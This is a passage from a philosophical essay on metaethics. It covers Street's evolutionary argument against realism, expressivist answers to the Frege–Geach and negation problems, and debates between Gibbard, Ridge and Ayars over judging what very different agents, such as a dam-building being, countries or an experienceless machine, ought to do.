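Street's evolutionary argument concerns how realists can explain our knowledge of reasons. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to do what will keep them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. Creatures with the opposite convictions would have walked off cliffs and attacked their young. Street thinks natural selection influenced these judgements indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies that we share with other animals and that affected what our ancestors believed once they could reflect. If we had evolved to be more like lions, males might feel that killing another male's offspring was called for, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street admits that the details are speculative, but her argument requires only the general outline.

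Realists must then say how natural selection is related to the independent facts about reasons. If there is no relation, Street says, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat, and who would arrive only by extraordinary luck. Realists may answer that human beings have spent thousands of years reflecting on their values, and that reflection can guide us towards the facts. Street replies that we can only test some of our values against others, so if selection has distorted nearly all of them, we are comparing one unreliable judgement with another.

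Suppose instead that selection favoured people who could recognise what they had reason to do. Parfit suggests this when he compares our responsiveness to reasons with the cheetah's speed and the giraffe's neck. Street treats it as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. On her account, people who felt called on to protect their children had more surviving children, which explains why the feeling spread, whether or not it was correct. Her explanation is simpler because it doesn't mention independent normative truths, and she also finds it clearer and more informative about why we hold these values and not others. Constructivists don't face the dilemma because they think reasons depend on what we value, so it is no surprise that creatures whose values evolved can know something about their reasons.

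Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, replies that Street's argument depends on the assumption that creatures on other evolutionary paths would mostly have held false moral beliefs, so that we would have needed great luck to hold true ones. But their beliefs conflict with ours only if they use the same concepts. If the lion-like people have a concept that merely resembles our concept of wrongness, they can accept that killing the cubs isn't "wrong" in their sense without contradicting us. Dogramaci discusses theories on which, within certain limits, the correct interpretation of a creature's beliefs is the one that makes as many of them true as possible. On such a theory, the history that gives a species its moral beliefs also gives it the concepts they involve, so the species may be almost guaranteed to apply those concepts correctly.

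If realists accept this ingenious reply, they can still say that the being has a reason to spare the town. But if the being says in its own language that it "ought" to build the dam, they may have to allow that this is true in its sense of the word. Dogramaci also defends a less demanding realism than Enoch's. He is a minimalist about truth and facts, and he thinks that expressivism is compatible with everything he defends. So even if he has answered Street, he hasn't explained how anyone could know irreducibly normative facts that cause nothing.

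Enoch answers that selection could have led us towards such facts without our ancestors detecting them. If survival is at least somewhat good, and selection made us value things that promote it, our values will tend to be roughly right. Street would say that Enoch has no right to assume at this stage that survival is good. His answer also helps little with the case of the being in the valley. If that being evolved too, it probably values its own survival, but that doesn't give it any insight into the value of ours.

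*Moral lottery* (2011), a blog post replying to Street, considers an alien species. If we know only that these aliens evolved somewhere, we have no reason to expect their moral beliefs to be reliable, so we would do better to look at how they judge and act. If they are sympathetic and altruistic, we can be fairly confident that they are on the right track, whatever made them that way. The being in the valley does badly by this test. Street would object that the test relies on our own values, which she has called into question. Realists can reply that we also have to use our eyes to check our eyesight. But we can explain how eyes respond to light, and realists have no comparable explanation of how minds respond to facts that have no effects. This is a serious gap in their theory of knowledge, though it doesn't show that the facts don't exist. The being could have a reason to spare the town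 even if neither it nor the speaker on the hillside could find out.

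## Can expressivism explain "ought" in complex sentences?

The speaker on the hillside may want to reason from her judgement about the being. She might tell her neighbour:

1. The being ought to stop.
2. If the being ought to stop, we ought to warn it.
3. So we ought to warn it.

The argument is valid, because nobody can consistently accept lines 1 and 2 and reject line 3. On Gibbard's account, line 1 expresses a plan to stop if one is the being. But someone can accept line 2 while still undecided about whether the being ought to stop and whether to warn it, so neither half of line 2 expresses a plan. If the meaning of "the being ought to stop" is the plan it expresses, those words change meaning between lines 1 and 2. The argument would then be invalid, like one that uses "bank" to mean a lender in one line and the side of a river in the next.

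Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem. Peter Geach raised it, drawing on Gottlob Frege's distinction between the content of a sentence and the act of asserting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*, much if not all recent innovation in non-cognitivist theory comes from attempts to answer it.

Expressivists must explain both why a speaker who accepts lines 1 and 2 can't deny line 3 and why she is under pressure to accept it. In *Finagling Frege*, Schroeder (2007) imagines a woman who believes that stealing is wrong, and that if stealing is wrong then murder is wrong, but who says she hasn't made up her mind about murder. She is plainly irrational, even though she hasn't denied anything that follows from her beliefs.

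### Pairs of worlds and plans

Gibbard's solution is to describe each sentence by what it rules out. A possible world, in this context, is a complete way that the facts might be, and a hyperplan is a complete plan for living. In 1990 Gibbard used a complete system of norms for the same purpose. A pair made up of one world and one hyperplan settles every question of fact and every question about what to do. Yalcin (2022), in *Modeling with Hyperplans*, sets out the 2003 version in detail. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

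- A situation consists of a world, an agent in it and a time. For each situation, a hyperplan permits at least one of the acts open to the agent and forbids any others.
- A pair fits a factual sentence if the sentence is true in the pair's world.
- A pair fits "the being ought to stop" if, for the being's situation in that world, the hyperplan permits only acts that involve stopping.
- A pair fits "not P" if it doesn't fit P.
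- A pair fits "if P, then Q" unless it fits P but not Q.

The content of a sentence P, written [P], is the set of pairs that fit it. An argument from P and Q to R is valid when every pair that fits both premises also fits the conclusion, or [P] ∩ [Q] ⊆ [R]. "The being ought to stop" has the same content on its own as it has after "if", so its meaning doesn't change from one line of the argument to the next. The rule for "if" is a simplification, since Gibbard thinks that ordinary "if" sentences about facts express high confidence in one thing given another.

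Suppose there are only two worlds and two hyperplans. In world A people live in the town, and in world B they have all moved away. Everyone in the valley can see which world they are in. Both hyperplans require a builder to stop if the dam would drown people, and permit it to carry on otherwise. When a builder is about to drown people, hyperplan G requires bystanders to warn it, while hyperplan H requires them to stay hidden. When nobody is in danger, both leave bystanders free to warn or not.

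| Pair | "The being ought to stop" | "If the being ought to stop, we ought to warn it" | "We ought to warn it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and G | fits | fits | fits |
| A and H | fits | ruled out | ruled out |
| B and G | ruled out | fits | ruled out |
| B and H | ruled out | fits | ruled out |

Line 1 rules out both pairs that contain world B, and line 2 rules out the pair A and H. The only remaining pair, A and G, fits line 3. Checking four pairs can't prove that the argument is valid, but it is valid in general because line 2 rules out any pair that fits line 1 but not line 3.

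Gibbard represents a person's state of mind as the set of pairs she hasn't ruled out, and she accepts a sentence when all of these pairs fit it. Once the speaker accepts lines 1 and 2, every pair she has left fits line 3, so she accepts that too. This result is stronger than Schroeder asked for, and too strong, since real people often fail to draw the conclusions of their own views. Yalcin points out that similar models of belief have the same fault, and that philosophers deal with it by treating a person as having more than one state of mind.

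Pairs are particularly useful for judgements about other agents. The speaker may be certain how builders should treat people and still not know whether the being ought to stop, because she doesn't know whether anyone lives in the town. In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), Gibbard concedes to Yalcin that Holmes's judgement about what he himself ought to do now doesn't require pairs, since a set of worlds and a separate set of hyperplans would do. But Watson's judgement about Holmes still depends on which combinations of world and hyperplan Watson allows.

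### The negation problem

A realist could use the same pairs and add that one of the hyperplans is correct. Silk (2015), in *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist*, stresses that expressivists must also say which states of mind the sets of pairs stand for. They then have to explain why two sentences conflict by explaining why the states of mind conflict. This is hard even for the word "not", as three possible speakers show:

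- One doesn't judge that the being ought to stop, perhaps because she has never thought about it.
- One judges that it is not the case that the being ought to stop, so it may carry on.
- One judges that the being ought not to stop, so it has to carry on.

If judging that the being ought to stop is planning to stop in its situation, then the speaker with no view lacks that plan, and the speaker who thinks the being has to carry on has a plan not to stop. There is no other place for a "not" in "she plans to stop", so expressivists have no plan to attribute to the speaker who thinks that the being may carry on. They could say that she permits carrying on. But permitting it and requiring the being to stop then look like two separate attitudes, and expressivists have to explain why nobody can consistently have both.

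Sinclair (2011) holds that an account of negation must keep a sentence's meaning constant when we add "not", must work for any topic, and must explain why a sentence and its negation are inconsistent. Gibbard's pairs do well on the first two requirements, because "not" selects the remaining pairs whether the sentence is about the dam or about what to do. Inconsistency causes trouble because Gibbard explains permission through disagreement but takes disagreement itself as basic. On his account, a person with a complete plan either rejects an act or rejects rejecting it, so to think that the being may carry on is to disagree with ruling that out.

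Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, denies that Gibbard or other expressivists have explained the inconsistency. Believing that the dam is finished conflicts with believing that it isn't because the two beliefs have inconsistent contents, and planning to stop conflicts with planning not to stop for the same reason. But ruling out an act and permitting it are different attitudes to the same act, and anyone who merely declares them inconsistent assumes what she was supposed to explain. Schroeder's solution is to give the attitude more structure, so that to think an act wrong is to be *for* blaming people for it, and to think it not wrong is to be *for* not blaming them for it. Both judgments then involve the same attitude, which a person can't coherently take towards both blaming and not blaming.

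Gibbard had already answered in 2003 that his opponents also assume something, since they explain inconsistency using an unexplained notion of truth. "It's a thieving world," he writes, "and I'm no worse than the others." Yalcin thinks this reply is too quick, because philosophers such as Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis have tried to explain how beliefs get their contents. Even if both sides rely equally on unexplained assumptions, Silk describes a case that Gibbard's reply doesn't address. Someone might reject a ban on carrying on because she thinks people should take no stance on the matter. She disagrees with ruling it out but doesn't permit it either. Gibbard therefore needs a special kind of disagreement, and it is fair to ask him what it is.

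### Indifference, indecision and preference

In *Negation for Expressivists* (2006), Jamie Dreier distinguishes indifference from indecision. Suppose the being has agreed to move its dam and could use either of two empty gorges. One watcher thinks either would be fine, while another can't decide which it ought to use. Neither watcher plans for one gorge over the other. Hyperplans can represent the difference, because the indifferent watcher has ruled out every hyperplan that doesn't permit both gorges, while the undecided one has left some of those open. But an expressivist also has to explain what makes these descriptions true of the two watchers, and she can't just say that the indifferent one *believes* the gorges to be equally good.

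According to Silk, Dreier suggests defining indifference in terms of preference. You are indifferent between two options if you prefer neither to the other, anything you prefer to one you also prefer to the other, and anything you prefer one to you also prefer the other to. Someone who can't decide between a doughnut and ten jellybeans may still be undecided if offered eleven jellybeans instead. She prefers eleven jellybeans to ten but doesn't prefer them to the doughnut, so the definition correctly counts her as undecided rather than indifferent between the doughnut and ten jellybeans.

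Silk thinks the definition can give the wrong result. Chip has never compared chocolate ice cream with vanilla. He would rather win the lottery than eat either, and would rather eat either than be stabbed. If he has no other relevant preferences, the definition counts him as indifferent when he is really undecided. A parent who can save only one of two children raises a different problem. She prefers neither outcome, and adding a free box of tissues to one wouldn't make her prefer it, so she isn't indifferent. But if she has thought it through and concluded that the two can't be ranked, she isn't undecided either.

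Silk starts instead from weak preference, which means ranking one option at least as high as another. Someone who is indifferent between two options weakly prefers each to the other, while someone who treats them as incomparable weakly prefers neither. On his account, a speaker who says that the being ought to stop expresses a ranking on which it stops in all the possibilities she ranks highest. If she says that it's not the case that it ought to stop, she expresses a ranking on which it carries on in at least some of them. No single ranking can meet both conditions, so she can't coherently accept both sentences. Saying that the being may carry on expresses the second kind of ranking, so the account needs no separate attitude for permission.

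This is a good answer to Schroeder. It assumes that something is wrong with incoherent preferences, but decision theorists have to explain that anyway. It fits less well with the case of Brutus, who thinks Caesar ought to stay at home but wants him to go out. If "ought" expressed a ranking of what happens, Brutus would be incoherent. However, Silk doesn't insist on his choice of attitude, so an expressivist could say that Brutus is ranking what to do *if he is Caesar*. That would combine Silk's logic with Gibbard's contingency plans.

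### Hyperplans without planning

Yalcin proposes keeping hyperplans as a model but dropping Gibbard's explanation of them. For Gibbard, a world in the model stands for a completely opinionated state of belief, and a hyperplan stands for a completely decided state of planning, so he explains states of mind in terms of other states of mind. Yalcin treats worlds and hyperplans as abstract objects we use to describe a mind, much as decision theorists use probabilities to describe how confident someone is. He can then explain inconsistency as most philosophers do, by incompatible contents. His view is still expressivist because he asks what it is to *think* that the being ought to stop, and his answer doesn't mention normative facts.

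Yalcin also denies that normative judgement is planning. When two options tie, as the two roads home do, a person can decide on one without thinking he ought to take it. Yalcin concludes that normative judgement is a state of its own, which we can model without reducing it to anything else. This view avoids several difficulties about the word "plan", but it gives up one of Gibbard's best arguments, that everyone already understands what planning is.

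In his reply, Gibbard drops the word "plan" and holds instead that to believe someone ought to do a thing is to *require* it of oneself for the case of being in exactly that person's situation. As in his earlier answer about ties, he treats picking among the acts one permits oneself as a separate step. A critic may suspect that permitting oneself an act is just believing it permissible, which would make the explanation circular. Gibbard answers that we can identify permitting, requiring and forbidding each by its role in bringing a person to act.

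He doesn't apply this answer to negation, but it helps there. To forbid an act is to take it off the list of options, and to permit it is to leave it on, so a person who tries to do both can't finish deliberating. That explains why the two attitudes clash in practice. Schroeder could still ask why a breakdown in deliberation should amount to a contradiction between sentences.

### When "ought" expresses no practical state

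Expressivists also have to explain uses of "ought" that seem to express nothing practical. A lawyer may tell a client that he has to report a liability, then add that the client may prefer to conceal it. A critic of capitalism may say that one ought to put profit before fairness, meaning that capitalist standards require it, and then ask whether that is really the thing to do. Pekka Väyrynen calls this the problem of diverse uses. "Ought" is unlikely to be ambiguous in the way "bank" is, because its counterparts in many other languages have the same range of uses. But if it has one meaning in all these uses, it is hard to see how that meaning could come from expressing plans.

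Toppinen and Venesmaa, in *Unified (Enough) Metasemantics for Expressivists*, reply by distinguishing what "ought" means from why it means that. For illustration, they borrow an account from linguistics on which something ought to happen if it happens in all the possibilities that rank highest by the relevant standards. Expressivism is then a theory of why "ought" has this meaning, and the explanation can differ between uses. The lawyer expresses a belief about what the law requires, while the speaker on the hillside expresses a practical state of mind.

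Väyrynen and Daniel Wodak object that if beliefs are enough to explain the lawyer's "ought", it would be simpler to use them to explain every "ought". Toppinen and Venesmaa answer that a theory must also explain disagreement. If two watchers judge the dam by different standards, and each only believes something about what her own standards require, both beliefs may be true. Yet the watchers seem to disagree about what the being ought to do.

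Wodak also thinks it would be a strange coincidence if two such different states of mind gave "ought" exactly the same meaning. Toppinen and Venesmaa accept that this looks devastating for the simplest kind of expressivism, and they turn to relational expressivism. On this view, the speaker opposes acts that violate a certain standard and believes that flooding the town is one of them. A utilitarian and a Kantian would have different standards in mind, but their attitudes and beliefs would be related in the same way. The lawyer has only a belief about a standard. Since both uses of "ought" involve such a belief, their shared meaning is no longer surprising. But a normative judgement is now partly a belief, which makes this a form of hybrid expressivism, and critics can ask whether the speaker's opposition contributes to the meaning of her words or merely accompanies them.

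### If expressivists can't solve these problems

*Being For* (Schroeder 2008) argues that until the negation problem is solved, it is far from clear that expressivism even could be true. If none of the answers works, expressivists can't explain what the speaker means by "The being ought to stop". But they can't explain "Tom ought to apologise" either, since people also use it within longer sentences, such as "If Tom ought to apologise, we ought to tell him" and "It's not the case that Tom ought to apologise". These difficulties arise whether or not the agent shares the speaker's norms.

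A failure would therefore be a reason to look for another theory of "ought" in general, probably one on which normative judgements are beliefs. It wouldn't show that "ought" applies only within a community. On a new theory, whether "ought" applies to the being might depend on its motives, as Harman holds, or the being might have reasons that it cares nothing about, as realists hold. If expressivists succeed, they can treat Tom and the being alike, because in both cases the speaker supplies the hyperplans and the agent supplies only the situation.

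## Can anyone plan for being a very different agent?

On Gibbard's later theory, the speaker on the hillside has to be able to plan for being the creature with the dam, which may be less like her than any human has ever been. People also judge even stranger agents, such as countries.

### Could I turn out to be Caesar?

Brutus plans to stay at home if he is Caesar. But however differently history had gone, he could not have been Caesar, so he seems to be planning for something impossible.

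Gibbard answers that the possibility is epistemic, meaning that it concerns what a person can't rule out with complete certainty rather than how the world might have gone. *Expressivism and Collectives* quotes his example from his own family. Gibbard is sure that Harold Gibbard was his genetic father. If he is right, nobody else could have been, because another man's child would have been a different person. But he might conceivably be wrong, and he can decide now whether he would then honour the man who raised him or the man who fathered him and left. It is far less likely that he is Julius Caesar, but he can't quite rule that out either, so he thinks he can plan for it.

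It is less clear why anyone would make such plans. Gibbard describes this planning as a rehearsal for life, and adds that people may have come to find it fascinating in itself. Ayars points out that we have opinions about what the president of Venezuela or a character in a fantasy novel ought to do, and that our ancestors can hardly have gained much from rehearsing for lives so remote from their own. Holmes's plan is for being Mrs Hudson, so it doesn't prepare him for an intruder in his own rooms. Ayars doesn't consider this objection decisive, and she is right, because a capacity that evolved for ordinary emergencies could easily be put to other uses.

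### Planning to be the United States

Ridge accepts that people can plan for being Superman, but he denies that anyone can plan for being the United States. Yet people often say what the United States ought to do. If he is right, these judgements can't be plans, and Gibbard's theory, which says they are, is false.

Ridge relies on functionalism, the view that a state of mind is an intention because of the part it plays in a person's thought and behaviour. Expressivists would find this hard to reject, since Gibbard and Blackburn have both described their own theories as forms of functionalism and identify normative judgements by what those judgements do. Ridge doesn't rest his case on how odd it sounds to plan for being a very different agent. Judging that Superman ought to use his heat vision doesn't feel like planning either, and expressivists have to say anyway that normative judgements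 may not be what they seem.

People who intend to do something usually believe that they intend to do it, a condition Ridge takes from the philosopher Richard Holton. Someone who says that Frankenstein ought not to have made his monster may agree that she wouldn't make one in his place. But someone who thinks that the United States ought to invade Iraq will deny having any plan to invade Iraq if he turns out to be the United States. Gibbard could say that people don't recognise these plans because they are so peculiar. Ridge answers that being Frankenstein is peculiar too, and people don't deny having a plan for that.

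Intending to do something also involves being disposed to try to do it. Suppose I plan to go to war with Germany if I am the United States in 1940. Then I should be disposed to try if I came to believe that I was. But I would believe that only if I were deluded. It is hard to say what would even count as one person's trying to go to war with Germany, and what I did would depend unpredictably on the details of my delusion. Ridge therefore concludes that no individual can have such a plan.

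Gibbard might insist that we do have these plans, and that having one depends on what we would do when deluded. But a historian who thinks that the United States ought to have gone to war in 1940 might hide under the bed if she went mad in the relevant way. On that view, she would lack the plan, but she still has the judgement. Ridge contrasts her with an alcoholic who plans on Wednesday not to drink on Saturday, although he expects to give in. The alcoholic at least believes that he has this plan, and he may arrange to stay away from bars, whereas nobody takes precautions in case they become a country.

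These arguments may seem to rule out too much, because a person who believes that he is Superman is normally deluded too. Ridge replies that you might, just conceivably, be dreaming now, and might wake up with heat vision, facing a giant robot. You would then believe that you were Superman without being deluded. You might also wake up as an android or an intelligent dolphin. But you couldn't wake up as the United States, because a country has no experiences of its own, though its citizens do. So if we ask only what people would do when they reasonably believed they were in the situation, the question makes sense for Superman but not for the United States. Ridge admits that he has no conclusive argument that planning for being a state is impossible.

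### Does the agent need to have experiences?

Ridge groups the android with Superman because he presumes it would have experiences. It seems to follow, though he doesn't say so, that a machine without any experience belongs in the same group as the United States. Nobody could wake up as such a machine, so nobody could plan for being it, and on Gibbard's theory nobody could judge what it ought to do.

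"Ought" could still apply to the machine. People do judge what states ought to do, and Ridge concludes from this that Gibbard has misdescribed those judgements. He would presumably say the same about judgements of the machine.

The possibility is epistemic, so it also depends on what the judge can rule out. Suppose the builder of the dam is a machine, and two watchers agree about the river, the town and what the machine ought to do. One suspects the machine has experiences and the other is certain it has none. By Ridge's test, only the first can plan for being the machine. Yet their judgements seem to be the same, and neither would withdraw theirs if they changed their mind about the machine's experiences. So either a person can plan for being an agent without experiences, or the judgement isn't a plan.

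The first option has some merit. A chess player can work out what a computer program ought to move by looking at the board, and her answer doesn't change if she becomes convinced that the program feels nothing. She needs to know which moves are open to it and what each would lead to. Ministers do much the same when they ask what their country should do about a hostile neighbour. Experience matters when it is part of what is at stake, as when a patient decides whether to have an operation without an anaesthetic, but not every decision is like that.

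Shea considers a similar suggestion, that a collective can have a practical position even if there is nothing it is like to be that collective. When we say that two doubles partners should regain their focus, we may be talking about the team, and there are things for the team to do. She grants that we might be able to plan for being the team, but points out that many judgements about more than one person aren't about a team. When we say that John and Jim should both pass an exam, we mean that each should pass it individually, not that they should share out the questions.

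We also can't always replace such a judgement with one about each man. In a variant of Shea's earlier case, Ann and Bob's great-aunt finds more than one visitor overwhelming. Bob should visit because he promised to, and Ann should visit because Bob won't, but it isn't true that they should both visit. So judging that two people should both do something is more than judging that each should, and Gibbard has to say whom we plan to be when we make the joint judgement. Shea notes that there is nothing it is like to be two people at once, so Ridge's test would also rule out planning for the pair. But a simpler explanation for why we can't plan for them is that John and Jim don't form a single agent with a choice to make. That explanation wouldn't rule out planning for the United States, or for a machine that compares sites and chooses one.

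A defender of Gibbard still has to explain the word "I" in "if I am the United States". If nobody could find herself in that position, someone working out what to do there isn't obviously planning for herself. Ridge discusses imagining an individual who is as much like the United States as possible. But an individual can't go to war in the sense that a country can, and what such an individual ought to do might differ from what the country ought to do. Experience therefore seems to be the right test of whether I can imagine turning out to be some agent, but a poor test of whether I can work out what that agent should do. Gibbard's theory requires me to do both, because it explains judgements about others as plans for oneself.

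### Why Gibbard can't simply leave himself out

Gibbard could try saying that to judge that someone ought to do something is to intend to do what one can to get them to do it. A person can intend to do what little she can to stop her country from invading Iraq without imagining that she is a country.

Ridge objects that this brings back the difficulty about agent-relative reasons. In his chess example, he sees that his opponent, Jones, ought to move his knight to avoid checkmate. The revised theory implies that this judgement gives him some motivation to tell Jones, but he may have none. Preferences do no better than intentions, because an attitude about what to do or want if one is the other agent faces the problem about states, while an attitude in favour of the other agent's acting in a certain way faces the problem raised by the chess example.

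Theories based on emotion escape this dilemma. Gibbard's 1990 account of moral wrongness needs only a small change, so that judging an act wrong requires only thinking it rational to resent the act. People can resent what a country does even if a country can't feel guilty. But someone who thinks Jones ought to move his knight doesn't thereby think it would make sense to resent him if he didn't. The problem therefore remains for the all-things-considered "ought".

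Claims about what the United States ought to do seem to differ from claims about what its officials ought to do. Ridge imagines someone who thinks that the country ought to pass a petrol tax, but also that her own senator ought to keep his promise to vote against new taxes. A thoroughgoing egoist could go further and believe that the country ought to pass the tax, because it would serve the country's ends, but that no politician ought to vote for it, because each would lose office. His view may be implausible, but he doesn't contradict himself.

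Another suggestion is that we pretend to be the country and plan within the pretence. Ridge observes that a father who plays Darth Vader with his son may "plan" to destroy a planet, but doesn't thereby judge that anyone in Vader's position ought to. If the boy would rather spare the planet when his turn comes, they disagree about how to play the game, not about what Vader ought to do.

### Moving the other agent into a belief

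Ridge's own theory, ecumenical expressivism, divides a normative judgement into two parts. One is a normative perspective, a set of fairly stable intentions to reject certain standards for deciding what to do, and to deliberate and act only in ways that the remaining standards allow. The other is an ordinary belief about what all the remaining standards require. If I judge that the United States ought to tax petrol, I have these intentions and believe that every standard I haven't rejected would require the United States to adopt the tax.

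I never have to plan for being a country, because the country appears only in the belief. People can have beliefs about what a rule requires of a country, just as they can about what it requires of a neighbour. The theory also handles the chess game. Suppose I accept a standard that requires each player to do what will help him win. I can believe it requires Jones to move his knight, but my intention to live by the standard gives me no motive to tell him.

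On this theory, the speaker in the valley example rejects any standard that permits drowning a town for the sake of a lake. She also believes that the standards she hasn't rejected require the being to leave the river alone. If these standards apply to all rational agents, they apply to the being whatever it is like inside, and to a machine without experiences if it counts as a rational agent.

Ridge leaves open a problem about reasons that only a collective could have. Someone might think, for example, that a state has a reason to act simply because the act would carry out the general will of its citizens. But a person's normative perspective guides that person's own choices, so it is unclear why an individual would accept or reject a standard that could never apply to them. Ridge suggests that such reasons may rest on more general ones. Carrying out the general will might be a form of integrity,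 which individuals can have too. He also considers a Kantian principle that all rational agents must be able to accept every fundamental standard. Still, his theory implies that nobody can think of a reason as fundamental if only collectives could have it, and he concedes that this may be a disadvantage.

The same difficulty could arise with other outsiders. A being that reproduced by dividing in two, with both halves remembering the same past, might have reasons concerning its other half that no human could have. The difficulty doesn't affect the case of the dam, because humans can also flood valleys.

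Ridge also wants the belief to solve the Frege–Geach problem, since beliefs about what standards require can follow from one another in the usual way. Lenman (2019), in *An Ecumenical Matter?*, replies that this works only if the normative perspective is itself consistent. If I have conflicting policies about which standards to reject, an accurate description of what they allow may be inconsistent too. An expressivist must therefore still explain what makes attitudes consistent, the problem that made negation so difficult.

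Lenman also presents Ridge with a dilemma about how much a normative perspective contains. If it is a whole moral outlook, such as utilitarianism, a utilitarian and a conservative Christian who argue about sex outside marriage seem to be talking past each other, since each is describing what his own standards allow. Many people also think torture is wrong without having any general outlook. If the perspective is very thin, so that someone who thinks torture wrong need only reject standards that permit it, we learn nothing new from the added belief. Lenman thinks we might then as well return to Gibbard.

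Gibbard's 1990 theory, which is the one Lenman has in mind, faces much the same problem that Ridge leaves open. On that theory, a person accepts or rejects systems of norms. Such a system can include a norm for states, and accepting it doesn't obviously require a plan for being a state, so the theory may avoid the earlier problem about countries. But Gibbard explains accepting a norm partly by its tendency to govern the person who accepts it, and a norm that only a state could follow can't govern a person.

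Ridge has an answer to the worry about talking past each other. *Chapter 6* (2014), part of an online reading group's summary of his book, explains that he thinks two people disagree about what someone should do if they would give that person conflicting advice in ideal circumstances, where both were honest and candid. This account can apply to outsiders because it doesn't require anyone to give the advice or the outsider to listen. Lenman mentions a counterexample in which two people disagree about whether a couple should sleep together, but both may value autonomy so much that they give the same advice, which is to think carefully and decide for themselves. Dreier has raised the case of one person who thinks that an agent must do something and another who thinks that the agent may do as he likes. In the discussion that follows *Chapter 6*, Ridge replies that "do it" and "do it or don't,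 as you please" are in a sense incompatible advice, though he admits that explaining the sense would take more work.

### Deciding for someone else

Ayars, for whom judging that Mary should leave her marriage is deciding that Mary leave, keeps the judgement practical and drops the planner's "I". She has three objections to Gibbard's version:

- If you plan to go to the beach today and I plan to stay at home, we don't disagree. Similarly, your plan for being Mary is about what you are to do and mine is about what I am to do, so Ayars can't see how they conflict.
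- When we gossip about Mary, we are talking only about her, but Gibbard makes my judgement partly about me.
- Suppose an egomaniac thinks that everyone should always do what is best for him, and he doesn't know whether he is Mary. He accepts that if he is Mary, he should do what is best for himself. He doesn't accept that Mary should do what is best for herself, because she may be someone else. On Gibbard's theory these would be the same judgement.

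Gibbard's answer to the objection about disagreement is that people have good reason to treat conflicting plans as disagreements. The objection about subject matter is harder for him to answer.

On Ayars's view, one person can decide for another, even though my decisions don't move another person's limbs. In her example, we are at a restaurant where you know the menu and my tastes better than I do, and I ask you to choose my meal. You consider my budget and what I like, and tell me I should get the burrito. If all goes well, I order it, and your decision has done what my own would otherwise have done. Ayars doesn't think such a decision is an ordinary intention. She compares it to the instructions of a passenger who reads the map and settles which way to go while someone else drives.

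She also deals with the chess game this way, by distinguishing the person who makes a decision from the person whose job it is to carry it out. If I decide that Jones move his knight, it is his job to carry out the decision. My decision would succeed if it led him to move the knight, but it needn't give me any desire to help him. Ridge's objection holds against a theory on which I intend to bring the move about, but not against this one.

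Although Ayars doesn't apply her theory to states, it seems to avoid the problem about them too, since nobody has to imagine being the United States to decide that the United States is to tax petrol. The agent doesn't have to follow the decision either. Ayars lets a wife judge that her husband should stop cheating even though she knows he won't, because he could act on her decision. The being in the valley could likewise act on a decision that it leave the river alone. A river in flood couldn't act on anyone's decision, and a machine could do so only if it had something like intentions for the decision to guide.

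The drawback of Ayars's theory is its requirement that decisions about different people be jointly achievable. If there is one burrito left and you decide that I am to have it, you can't coherently decide to have it yourself. Ayars considers this requirement a strength, since it explains why we would find you puzzling if you told me to get the burrito and then ordered it yourself. But a burglar can surely think that the homeowner should call the police and that he himself should cut the telephone line. Ayars answers that he ought to say only that she should *try* to call and he should *try* to stop her, since both can try even though they can't both succeed. An egoist can likewise say that everyone should try to do what is best for themselves. Ayars concedes that her theory therefore gives no quick argument for altruism.

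This defence works for contests, but it doesn't help with Ann and Bob, who aren't competing. Once Bob has left for his holiday, Ann can simply go to the nursing home, and it would be odd to say only that she should try. Shea also considers the reply that Ann should visit only if Bob doesn't. That is true, but once we learn that he isn't going to visit, we conclude that Ann should, without any "if", while still holding Bob to his promise.

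In the valley, a watcher might think that the being ought to take down its dam and that, since it won't, the townspeople ought to do it. Nobody can take down the same dam twice, so on Ayars's theory the watcher couldn't coherently think both. This is a serious problem for a theory of judgements about outsiders, because when an agent ignores what it ought to do, someone else often has to do it. Gibbard can allow both judgements, as he can with Ann and Bob. Ridge can too, since the same acceptable standard can require the being to take down the dam and require the townspeople to do it if the being refuses.

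## Do outsiders who say "ought" mean what we mean?

Suppose the being in the valley has a language, and the townspeople learn some of it. Members of its species use the word "vorn" whenever they work out what to do, advise one another or find fault. The being tells a younger one that they vorn build where the banks are close together, and that a town in the way makes no difference. An interpreter who translates "vorn" as "ought" will report that the being and the speaker on the hillside disagree. But the being applies the word to acts that horrify people, so the interpreter may wonder whether "vorn" can mean "ought".

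### The missionary and Moral Twin Earth

R. M. Hare described a similar meeting in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that gives him their word for "good", their most general term of praise. He applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while the islanders apply it to bold people who collect more scalps than most. They find his choices odd, but they understand that he is praising the meek. Hare thought that the two sides plainly disagree. If the word's meaning lay in the qualities of the people it is applied to, his "good" would mean something like "gentle" and theirs something like "having many scalps", and both sides could be right. He concluded that the word's primary meaning is praise and that its descriptive meaning is secondary, and he treated "ought" in much the same way.

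Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons later turned a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam into a harder test. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes isn't H2O. Most philosophers agree that "water" there names the other liquid, so a visitor from Earth who says "That isn't water" doesn't contradict the locals. Horgan and Timmons called their planet Moral Twin Earth. Golub gives a simple version in *Normative reference as a normative question*. People on Earth apply "wrong" to acts that fail to maximise utility, and people on Moral Twin Earth apply it to acts that violate Kant's categorical imperative. On both planets the word guides what people do and how they criticise one another. It seems natural to say that the two peoples disagree about what is wrong, rather than that they use different words that happen to sound alike.

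These stories rely on readers' intuitions about translation, which not everyone trusts. Golub cites Janice Dowell, who argues that such intuitions carry little weight against a theory of what words refer to. That is a fair worry about stories set on other planets, since readers have little experience with such cases. But historians often face milder ones. A historian who reads that people once thought a man ought to duel over an insult doesn't conclude that they had no word for "ought".

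Expressivists can explain why. On Gibbard's account, a word means "ought" because of the state of mind it expresses, whatever people apply it to. If the being settles what to do by asking what it vorn do, the word expresses the being's plans, which conflict with the speaker's. The interpreter therefore has to watch how the being uses the word, because she can't learn its meaning from a list of the acts the being approves of.

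### Radical disagreement

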